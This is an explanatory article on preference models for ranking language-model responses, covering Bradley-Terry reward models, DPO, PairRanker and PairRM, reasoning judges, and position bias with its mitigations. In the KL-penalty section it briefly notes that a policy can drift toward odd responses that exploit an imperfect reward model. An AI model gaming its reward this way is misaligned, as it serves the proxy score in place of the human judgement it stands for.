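# Pairwise and general preference models for language-model responses

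## Comparisons, scores and probabilities: the background

A pairwise preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and two responses to it and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Developers use these models to pick the best of several responses from a language model, and to train language models to write responses that people prefer.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, where a response is one complete answer to a prompt. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and training changes these probabilities. When one response will be chosen from several, the responses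 are called candidates.

### Where the verdicts come from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and somebody has to write the rule for calculating that reward. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for good answers to open questions. Preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011, avoids the problem by asking which of two behaviours is better. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues recount in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It originally meant the same thing but now also covers other kinds of feedback.

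Comparing two answers is also much less work than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. A training record made from this comparison contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. "Chosen" means only that the response was judged better than the other one, so both responses in a pair can be wrong.

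According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), annotators usually compare two responses by marking a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. Most developers keep only the winner and discard the strength of the preference. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength in training, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains. Annotators can also rank a longer list, which yields many pairs at once. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Many developers now give a large language model the prompt, both responses and some instructions, and ask it which response is better.

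### Preference probability and log-odds score

Two people who see the same pair of responses often disagree, so a useful model predicts a probability and not just a winner. The preference probability, p, is the probability that a judge picks response A over response B for a given prompt. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret p as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers A.

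Under that interpretation, a probability of 0.6 could mean that six people in ten are certain of A and the other four are certain of B, or that everyone finds the two about equal and leans slightly towards A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists fatigue, ambiguity, and differences in expertise and values as other sources of noise in the verdicts. Some researchers therefore give each annotator a reliability factor, but the usual models pool everyone's verdicts.

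For calculation it is often easier to work with the log-odds score, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

s = log( p / (1 − p) )

At p = 0.5 the score is 0. A probability of 0.73 gives a score of about 1, and 0.88 gives about 2. If B is the favourite and A's probability is only 0.27, the score is about −1. To go back from score to probability one applies the logistic function, which has the symbol σ:

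p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score has two practical advantages over the probability. It can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so a neural network can output it directly. Swapping the two responses should turn p into 1 − p, which only changes the sign of the log-odds.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Nothing so far restricts how the probabilities for different pairs fit together. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians of those names published in 1952, adds a strong restriction. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Chess ratings rest on a similar idea. For language models it is convenient to write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward of the response. The formula then becomes

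P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

so the log-odds score is simply the difference of the two rewards.

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, their strengths are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, and A's share of the total is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Applying σ to the difference in rewards gives the same answer, since σ(1) = 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Only differences in reward can be inferred from comparisons, so the rewards for a prompt are fixed only up to an added constant, which may differ between prompts. A reward of 2 on one prompt and 5 on another is therefore no evidence that the second response is better.

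If a third response C has reward 0, B beats C with a log-odds score of 1, and A must beat C with a score of 2, or a probability of 0.88. No one has to compare A with C, because the other two comparisons determine the result. The model therefore needs fewer comparisons, but it can't represent cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A scalar reward model is a neural network that supplies the rewards. Developers usually take a trained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a small layer that turns the network's internal vector at the last token into a single number. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that vector has 4,096 entries. They then adjust the whole network to make this loss small on average over the dataset:

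loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The correction to the reward gap is also larger when the prediction is further off, and is proportional to 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the corrections balance when the gap is about 1, so a network can learn a probability from yes-or-no choices. As Liu and colleagues point out, this procedure is logistic regression on differences.

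Because the raw reward has no fixed zero, one cannot check a reward model by looking at its scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing how often the model picks the preferred response in unseen pairs, whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and how the systems that use it behave.

### Training on pairs and judging in pairs

The word "pairwise" can be confusing because it may describe either a model's training loss or its input. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on reward models, accurately calls the Bradley-Terry loss a pairwise ranking loss, since each training example contains two responses. But the network takes only one response at a time as input, even during training, and once trained it can score any response on its own. A joint pairwise model takes both responses as input together, in training and when it judges.

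Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) emphasized this difference in *LLM-BLENDER*. They noted that earlier rankers, including InstructGPT's reward model, learned from contrasts between candidates but then scored each candidate alone. They worried that good language models produce answers of similar quality. Two short responses may differ by only a few words and still differ a lot in helpfulness or harm, and even people find it hard to rate one answer without seeing the other. A network that receives both texts in one input can relate the words of one response directly to those of the other. The argument is reasonable, but the analogy with human raters doesn't by itself show that a network benefits from seeing both responses together.

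Munos and colleagues give a different reason for judging responses in pairs. A scalar reward summarises how a response fares against the other responses in the training data, so the best-fitting rewards can change if those responses come from a different language model, even with unlimited data. A model that takes both responses as input avoids this problem in principle, because it only has to learn the right probability for each pair. How much this matters depends on how badly the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. If the assumption holds exactly, one set of reward differences fits every pair, so the choice of pairs doesn't matter given enough data. Real datasets are also finite, and either kind of model may do poorly on responses unlike those in its training data.

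Scoring each response individually is still the most widely used pattern, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, describes it as suited to any method that needs a separate number for each response, and pairwise judging as suited to ranking, where only relative quality matters.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the general preference model (GPM), a design between the scalar and joint pairwise designs. GPM turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes the log-odds score from two vectors. The network handles one response at a time, as in the scalar design, but its richer output can represent cycles. The table compares the three designs. PairRM, a small, freely available ranker, is a common example of the joint pairwise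 design.

| Design | What the network reads in one run | What it outputs | How one gets the log-odds score | Runs to compare all pairs among 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | The prompt and one response | One number | Subtract one reward from the other | 10 |
| Joint pairwise model | The prompt and both responses | A verdict on that pair | Directly from the output | 45, or 90 with both orders |
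| Embedding-based model (GPM) | The prompt and one response | A vector | Combine the two vectors by a fixed formula | 10 |

The last column matters more as the number of candidates grows. With 100 candidates, a scalar or embedding-based model requires 100 runs, while a joint pairwise model requires 4,950 to compare every pair, even in only one order.

### From verdicts to better responses

The simplest use of a scalar reward model is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. A joint pairwise model does not score responses individually, so best-of-N selection also needs a rule for choosing a winner from the pairwise comparisons.

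Training does change the language model. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The obvious aim is a policy whose responses earn a high average reward. Pushed too far, this goes wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement and the policy can drift towards odd responses that happen to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference policy, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

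objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the policy and the reference are identical. The constant β sets how much drift from the reference a given gain in reward can justify. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used this KL penalty in 2026, but that many developers drop it when they train models to reason, where the rewards are harder to exploit.

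Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They started from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

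r = β × log( policy probability / reference probability ) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the difference, and the remainder goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference as the baseline.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by 1.39, so the log-odds score is 0.139 and the implied preference probability is only 0.53. For a score of 1, the ratios must differ by a factor of about 22,000. A chosen response of 200 tokens reaches that factor if each token becomes about 5 percent more likely and the probability of the rejected response doesn't change.

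Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed about as well as the reinforcement-learning methods of the time, or better. Later comparisons that Lambert reviews found it slightly worse, though it remains widely used because it is simple. DPO replaces the separate reward model with the policy itself, but it models preferences in the same way. The policy's implied reward is still one number per response, and the loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

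## Models that read both responses together

PairRanker, the joint pairwise model in the LLM-Blender paper, began as a way to pick the best of a language model's outputs when summarizing news, translating, or writing a sentence from given concepts. In *PairReranker*, Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022) first measured how much choosing well could improve scores. For summarization, a language model wrote 15 candidates for each news article. The candidates it rated most probable scored 21.48 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many adjacent word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one. Using the human summary to pick the best candidate each time raised the score to 27.74. A practical ranker has to find the better candidates without the human summary, which is hard when all the candidates come from one model and closely resemble each other. Jiang, Lin and Ren built a ranker that compares candidates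 directly. In 2023 they extended the design to general instructions and called it PairRanker.

### From two texts to two scores

PairRanker joins the prompt and both responses into one string. It puts a source marker before the prompt, a candidate-1 marker before the first response and a candidate-2 marker before the second. Each marker is a special token with its own vector.

The string then goes through DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with about 400 million parameters. An encoder turns each token of a text into a vector and doesn't generate text. In each of its layers, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of the other tokens' vectors. The network learns how to set the weights during training.

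Because both responses are in the same string, attention runs between them as well as within them. Suppose two answers to a history question are identical except that one gives the year 1648 and the other 1684. In a scalar reward model, the vector for "1648" can depend only on the prompt and the answer that contains it. In PairRanker, it can also depend on "1684", so the network can compare the two years directly.

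After the last layer, PairRanker keeps only the vectors at the three markers. It joins the source vector to the candidate-1 vector and feeds the result to a small five-layer network, which outputs a score for the first response. The same network scores the second response from the source vector and the candidate-2 vector. PairRanker subtracts the second score from the first, and a positive difference means the first response ranks higher. Each score depends on both responses, so the same response may score 1.5 against one alternative and −0.4 against another, which can't happen with a scalar reward.

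The training loss treats each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether that response wins:

loss = −log σ( s(winner) ) − log( 1 − σ( s(loser) ) )

If the winner scores 1 and the loser −1, the loss is 0.63. If the scores are swapped, it is 2.63. The formula that Jiang and colleagues print has only the winner's term, which a network could push toward zero by giving every response a high score. The formula is probably shorthand, since their appendix calls the loss binary cross-entropy, which includes the loser's term.

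With this loss, each score already estimates the log-odds that its response wins, so the difference between the two scores estimates twice the first response's log-odds. If the first response wins with probability 0.73, the ideal scores are 1 and −1, and their difference is 2. The difference has the right sign, so the ranker still picks the right winner, but applying σ to it would give a probability of 0.88, which is too high.

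### What counted as better in training

The loss requires a winner for every training pair, but Jiang and colleagues had no human judgments for theirs. They had a reference answer for each prompt, so they labeled the response closer to the reference as the winner. They measured closeness with BARTScore, which uses the probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given another. PairRanker can learn from several such measures at once, producing one output for each and averaging them. The main experiment used only BARTScore because it agreed with ChatGPT's rankings better than the other measures they tried.

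Eleven candidates make 55 pairs, and training on all of them would be slow. About five random pairs per prompt were enough. The candidate pool also included the reference answer. The order within each pair was random because the verdict can change when the responses swap places. The 2022 version used only one pair per input, the best candidate against the worst. That was an odd choice for a model meant to spot small differences, since random pairs include at least some close contests.

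### The MixInstruct experiment

To test the ranker, Jiang and colleagues built MixInstruct, a dataset of 110,000 prompts with reference answers, split into 100,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. They ran 11 open models on every prompt. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of the examples, so a good ranker could beat always using the same model.

For each test prompt, ChatGPT compared all 55 pairs of responses. It could choose either response, call both good or call both bad. Each response then received a rank from 1 to 11 based on its number of wins. Jiang and colleagues publicly released these verdicts for 4,771 test prompts.

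The two main baselines were rankers that score one response at a time. SimCLS encodes the prompt and the response separately and uses the similarity of the two vectors as the score. SummaReranker reads the prompt and one response together, as a scalar reward model does. The table shows the quality of the response each ranker placed first and how well its full ranking correlated with ChatGPT's.

| Way of choosing | Average ChatGPT rank (lower is better) | Choice in ChatGPT's top three | Pearson correlation with ChatGPT's ranking (×100) |
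|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.14 | 29.05% | 0.00 |
| Always Open Assistant, the best single model | 3.90 | 51.98% | – |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.54% | 41.13 |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.72% | 39.89 |
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65.12% | 46.98 |

Some alternatives did better than PairRanker on some measures. On BERTScore, another measure of similarity to the reference, PairRanker's choices scored 72.97, compared with 73.14 for SimCLS's choices and 74.68 for always using Open Assistant. PairRanker's choices were at least as good as Vicuna's response on 54.76% of the prompts, compared with 55.63% for SummaReranker's choices and 62.78% for Open Assistant alone.

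PairRanker beat other rankers and, more surprisingly, BARTScore, whose verdicts it learned from. Its choices had a better average rank (3.20) than those BARTScore made using the reference answer (3.69), even though PairRanker never saw the reference at test time. This is probably because similarity to one reference is a noisy sign of quality, and training on many prompts averages out some of the noise.

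ChatGPT judged the responses in all of these comparisons, and Jiang and colleagues say they couldn't afford a large human evaluation. ChatGPT had also written about 72% of the reference answers in MixInstruct, so a ranker that learns to prefer responses resembling those answers may do better with ChatGPT as judge than it would with people. SimCLS and SummaReranker would share that advantage if they learned from the same references, so the problem affects the comparison with single models more than the comparison between rankers. The base network is a bigger concern when comparing rankers, because the paper names DeBERTa as PairRanker's base but doesn't name one for the other two. A stronger base may account for part of the gap.

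### PairRM

PairRM, released in November 2023, keeps PairRanker's design and DeBERTa-v3-large base but was trained on preference judgments instead of similarity to a reference. The model card from LLM-Blender, the project behind both rankers, lists six training datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons and WebGPT comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, conversations from Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback, and a set of synthetic instructions. UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, although the card describes all six datasets as human preferences.

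PairRM also accepts longer texts than the earlier ranker, which read at most 128 tokens of the prompt and 128 of each response. PairRM has room for 2,048 tokens in total, nominally 1,224 for the prompt and 412 for each response. In the example code from Jiang and colleagues, a short prompt leaves more room for the responses, so a 48-token prompt allows 1,000 tokens for each. The code cuts off anything longer, so PairRM cannot detect a mistake that comes after the cutoff in a long proof or program.

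The card reports how often PairRM agreed with the verdicts in three test sets. Auto-J covers tasks such as summarization, exam questions and code. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. UltraRM is a scalar reward model about 30 times larger than PairRM.

| Test set and column on the card | PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | UltraRM (13 billion) | GPT-4 |
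|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, overall | 59.05% | 59.85% | 61.9% |
| HHH-Alignment, total average | 84.62% | 83.71% | 88.69% |
| MT-Bench, human preference | 59% | 56% | 63.87% |

Random guessing scores 50% on HHH-Alignment but only about 34% on MT-Bench, presumably because a tie is a third possible verdict there. PairRM is three to five points behind the 2023 version of GPT-4 on these totals. The gap is larger on Auto-J's coding pairs, where PairRM scored 58.33% and GPT-4 69.2%. LLM-Blender attributes PairRM's accuracy to both the joint reading and the training data. The model card has no experiment that separates their effects, and comparing PairRM with UltraRM doesn't separate them either, because the two models differ in data and base model as well as in design.

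### Using the next token as the verdict

A generative language model can also judge pairs of responses, using its next-token probabilities. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, to read a Reddit post and two summaries labelled A and B, then output the letter of the better summary. *LiPO* (2024) describes a similar ranker that takes the probability of the letter A as the preference probability. This ranker reached 73.23% accuracy on summaries and 69.75% on responses from AI assistants.

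The model also gives some probability to tokens other than A and B. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, remove that part by dividing:

p = p(A) / ( p(A) + p(B) )

If the model assigns probability 0.6 to the letter A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to everything else, the preference probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. The log-odds score is log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, which equals the difference between the model's raw outputs (logits) for the two letters. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B this way, with the two responses in random order.

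Munos and colleagues prompt their summarization model to act as an expert rater and output 1 or 2 for the better summary. They then apply σ to the logit of a single, arbitrarily chosen token. Any token works because training adjusts the network until that token's logit serves as the log-odds score.

These models need no new scoring network, so they start with whatever ability the language model already has to compare texts. The LLaMA version has a drawback, because each token can draw only on earlier ones. Tokens in response B can draw on response A, but not the reverse, and only the verdict can draw on both responses in full. T5 has an encoder, so attention runs both ways between the responses, as it does in PairRanker.

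### Judges that reason before the verdict

A language model can also write an analysis of both responses before it gives its verdict. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative Reward Models*, with LLaMA-3.1-8B as the judge. Without special training, the model agreed with 52% of the verdicts in UltraFeedback when it answered at once, barely better than chance, and with 68% when it reasoned first.

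A judge that reasons before giving its verdict is harder to train, because preference datasets contain verdicts but no reasoning. Mahan and colleagues had the model write its own reasoning for each pair of responses and checked whether its verdict matched the dataset. Training only on the reasoning that led to correct verdicts barely changed the agreement rate, which was 67.4%. Agreement rose to 73.9% when they paired reasoning that reached the right verdict with reasoning that reached the wrong one and trained on these pairs with the DPO loss. Training the model to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4 gave 62.6% agreement.

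In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", while response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge praised B's detail and chose B. The trained judge also noted that A lacked detail, but chose A because the user had asked for two species and B named three.

The benefit of reasoning was clearer on unfamiliar pairs. RewardBench is a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% on it, and a judge trained to give the letter immediately scored 78.9%. However, the reasoning judge's verdict was a majority vote over 32 separate analyses. Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, so the lead may disappear with a single analysis. Thirty-two analyses per pair also take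 far more compute than one run of a small ranker.

The difference was much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the reasoning judge scored 90.2%, slightly below the other trained models at about 94%. But on RewardBench's reasoning category it scored 87.2%, while the direct-letter judge fell to 70.8% and a scalar reward model did worse than chance. The models without written reasoning had apparently learned cues that worked for UltraInteract but failed elsewhere.

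### Does direct comparison catch small differences?

The original argument for joint reading was that a network can detect small differences between two responses better when it sees them together. The results on MixInstruct and PairRM's model card can't test this, because the competing models may differ in base network or training data. Four experiments hold the base network and training data fixed and change whether the model reads one response or two.

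| Experiment | Base model | Test pairs | Accuracy, one response at a time | Accuracy, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters | Reddit summaries | 71.3% | 73.2% |
| Munos and colleagues | T5X-XL, 3 billion | Reddit summaries with confident ratings | about 76% | about 78% |
| Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-3, 8 billion | RewardBench, chat | 99.4% | 98.3% |
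| | | RewardBench, hard chat | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| | | RewardBench, safety | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| | | RewardBench, reasoning | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Mahan and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | UltraFeedback | 73–74% | 73–74% |

On summaries, models that read both responses together score about two points higher than models that read one at a time. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues slightly favours joint reading, because their single-response model learned to label each summary "Good" or "Bad", so a decent summary that lost to an excellent one was labelled "Bad". A Bradley-Terry loss would have avoided this. The experiment by Munos and colleagues is cleaner, because both models take their output from one logit and the single-response model uses the Bradley-Terry loss. A two-point difference can matter in practice. When Zhao and colleagues used their rankers to choose training pairs for a summarization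 policy, human raters preferred the resulting summaries to an earlier RLHF model's 66% of the time with the joint ranker and 56% with the single-response one.

The eight-point gain on reasoning is the largest in the table, but Dong and colleagues used different learning rates and batch sizes for the two models, which complicates the comparison. The gain fits the claim about small differences, since many of RewardBench's coding pairs consist of a correct program and a copy with a small bug. However, the hard-chat category also contains pairs whose responses are difficult to tell apart, and the gain there was 0.7 points.

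Asking for a preference in a form the language model already handles may matter as much as having it read both responses together. Mahan and colleagues trained two joint models without written reasoning, one in the style of PairRM and one that outputs a letter. On UltraFeedback, neither was clearly better than the scalar model. On RewardBench, the letter model beat both the scalar model and the PairRM-style model. Since the PairRM-style model also reads both responses, joint reading can't fully explain the letter model's gains.

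Overall accuracy is a weak test of the claim because it mixes close pairs with easy ones. When Jiang and colleagues sorted news-summary pairs by how far apart the two candidates ranked, PairRanker was more accurate on pairs with wider gaps, so close pairs remained hard for it too. They also compared it with SummaReranker on the three original tasks, whose outputs differ in length. On news summaries of about 70 words, PairRanker's choices scored 47.39 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and SummaReranker's scored 47.16. On Chinese-to-English translations of about 31 words, PairRanker's choices scored 20.47 on BLEU, a similar measure for translation, and SummaReranker's scored 19.40. On the sentence-writing task, where outputs have about 13 words, SummaReranker's choices were worse than the language model's default output, while PairRanker's were better. Jiang and colleagues suggest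 that shorter candidates are more alike and so harder to score one at a time. The results fit their claim, but the three tasks differ in much more than length, and SummaReranker was built for summaries.

Dong and colleagues had both a scalar reward model and a pairwise preference model, and they used the scalar one to train their policy. It was about as accurate on tasks other than reasoning, and ranking many responses with it took much less computation. Their early policies had also begun to write overly long answers, and a length penalty is easy to subtract from a single score.

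## Why the order of the two responses matters, and how to remove its effect

A joint pairwise model takes two responses in one input, so one has to come first. The order shouldn't matter, but many models prefer a different response when the two swap places, an effect called position bias.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so an encoder with no other information could not tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Developers therefore add position encodings, numerical signals that mark each token's place in the text. These encodings also make the input (A, B) different from (B, A), and Jiang and colleagues name them as the reason PairRanker's verdict can change when the responses are swapped. In decoder models such as LLaMA, order also matters because only the second response can use information from the other.

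Training data can make the effect of order worse. If the chosen response came first in every training example, a network could reach nearly zero loss by always predicting that the first response is preferred.

### Splitting a score into preference and bias

Let f(A, B) be the log-odds that the first response in the input wins, when A comes first and B second. A model without position bias has f(B, A) = −f(A, B), which is the antisymmetry requirement. For any other model, two runs are enough to separate the preference from the bias:

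preference = ( f(A, B) − f(B, A) ) / 2

bias = ( f(A, B) + f(B, A) ) / 2

Swapping A and B changes the sign of the preference but not the bias, so the preference is the antisymmetric part of the score and the bias is the symmetric part.

Suppose f(A, B) = 1.4 and f(B, A) = 0.2. With A first, the model gives A a probability of 0.80. With B first, it gives B a probability of 0.55, so the two verdicts contradict each other. The preference is (1.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.6 in favour of A, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65. The bias is (1.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.8 in favour of whichever response comes first. The first score is the bias plus the preference, and the second is the bias minus the preference.

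The verdicts from the two orders contradict each other exactly when the bias is larger in magnitude than the preference, so contradictions are most likely for close pairs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is most pronounced when the two responses are similar in quality. Verdicts would change most often for such pairs even if the bias were the same for every pair.

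A quick test is to enter the same response twice. The true preference is then zero, so any nonzero score is bias. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, found that the size and direction of the bias vary from case to case, so measuring it once and subtracting it from every score won't correct them all.

### How often a swap changes the verdict

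Most published measurements concern judges that generate text, usually an analysis followed by a verdict. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 250 pairs of mathematical proofs. The correct proof in each pair is in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The other contains an error or, in 50 pairs, is Python code instead of a Lean proof. Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order. The last two columns of the table follow from the others by subtraction.

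| Judge | Right with the correct proof first | Right with the correct proof second | Right in both orders | Right only with it first | Right only with it second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% | 39.7% | 30.0% | 18.9% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% | 44.4% | 5.6% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 85.5% | 0.4% |

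DeepSeek-Prover, a model that specialises in writing Lean proofs, chose the first proof almost regardless of its content. Selene, a model trained as a judge, favoured the second.

Verdicts can also change by chance. Ulusan and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 1.0, where tokens are sampled randomly, so the same judge could reach different verdicts on the same input. Purely random errors would make the last two columns about equal. For Claude Opus 4.5 they differ by 15.3 points, which reflects a real lean towards the first position. The other 19.8 points of changed verdicts could come from chance, or from biases that favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

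Only repeated runs in the same order can separate these explanations. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues therefore measured three properties of 15 judges over more than 150,000 evaluations. Repetition stability is how reliably a judge gives the same verdict on an identical input, position consistency is how reliably it gives the same verdict when the two responses are swapped, and preference fairness measures how far it favours one position.

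A judge's position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders. This is stricter than ordinary accuracy, since random guessing scores 25% and a judge that always chooses the first response scores 0%. Comparing the two measures can therefore mislead. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged proofs in pairs, its accuracy averaged 77.4% over the two orders, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 59.8% of pairs. It reached 70.1% when it scored each proof alone, so judging the proofs together looks better than scoring them separately by average accuracy and worse by position-consistent accuracy. Counting ties between the two separate scores as mistakes also lowers the 70.1% figure.

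Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested five text-generating judges on six sets of pairs with the responses in the dataset's order, with every pair reversed, and with a random order for each pair. One judge was their own Rubric-ARM, which writes a list of criteria for the prompt and then checks both responses against it.

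RRM-7B, a judge that reasons before its verdict, showed the largest effect, on the instruction-following benchmark PPE-IFEval. It scored 75.8% with the responses in one order, 29.6% in the other and 51.0% in random order. Its average over the two fixed orders was 52.7%, and a judge that chose only by position would average 50%. The 75.8% score therefore came mostly from how the dataset happened to order the responses in each pair.

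Averaged over the six sets, the gap between a judge's best and worst result was 22.1 points for RRM-7B, 4.6 and 6.2 for two versions of RM-R1-7B (also a reasoning judge), and 1.3 for Rubric-ARM. A small gap does not rule out an order effect, because a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% before and after the swap if the better response comes first in half of the pairs. *FormalRewardBench* avoids this problem because the correct proof is always in a known position.

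There is less evidence on trained classifiers, which output a probability without writing any text. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, describe Pairwise-RL, a training method from ByteDance. Its preference model answers "yes" or "no" to whether one response is better than the other, and the probabilities of those two words give the preference probability. After training on 261,760 human comparisons, the model had these accuracies:

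| Test pairs | One order | Other order | Average of both probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Chinese data, similar to the training data | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| External prompts, unlike the training data | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% |
| RewardBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 91.0% |

The gap between the two orders is under one point on two sets and 3.9 points on the unfamiliar prompts. The developers had already trained the model to resist position bias, so these figures show the bias that remained.

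There seems to be no published test of PairRM that swaps the two responses and counts how often the verdict changes. The Pairwise-RL figures are the closest substitute, but they come from a generative language model rather than a small encoder like PairRM's. PairRM users can run the test on their own data, since it needs only two runs per pair and no human labels.

### Reducing the bias during training

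Randomizing the order of the two responses in each training example, as PairRanker does, adds no computation. In principle this removes the effect of order, because the best possible score is the log-odds of people's preference, which is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the responses flips its sign. A real network only approximates that score, so order can still have some effect.

Training a judge on data balanced for order may not remove its position bias. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-generating judge of creative writing. To collect example analyses, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 pairs in both orders, and it scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs that it judged correctly in both orders and trained Qwen3-32B-Base on both versions of each. Although these examples were balanced, the new judge leaned towards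 the second response.

This lean mostly disappeared in the next stage, where reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for correct verdicts. The share of verdicts for the first response moved towards 50%, though it still fluctuated between training batches. Jia and colleagues reduced the fluctuation by giving less weight to correct verdicts for the position the judge chose more often in that batch. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favour the first position, a correct verdict for a first response has a weight of 40/50, or 0.8, and a correct verdict for a second response has a weight of 60/50, or 1.2.

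An unbiased judge chooses the first response 50% of the time when the data are balanced, but reaching 50% doesn't prove that the bias has gone, because a judge could favour the first position on half of the pairs and the second on the rest. Jia and colleagues report the overall share but not how many individual verdicts stay the same when the responses are swapped.

A consistency penalty works on each pair separately. Xu, Zuo and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch and add this term to the usual loss:

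penalty = ( probability that A wins with A first − probability that A wins with B first )²

In the worked example, the two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.45, so the penalty is 0.124. Pairwise-RL multiplies it by 0.1, which adds about 0.012 to the loss. If the annotator chose A, the ordinary loss averages 0.51 over the two orders, so the weighted penalty is small by comparison. A much heavier penalty would be risky, because a model can reduce it to zero by giving every pair a probability of 50%. Processing both orders doubles the training computation per pair but doesn't increase the computation needed for a verdict after training. Xu, Zuo and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so we can't tell how much it contributed beyond training on both orders.

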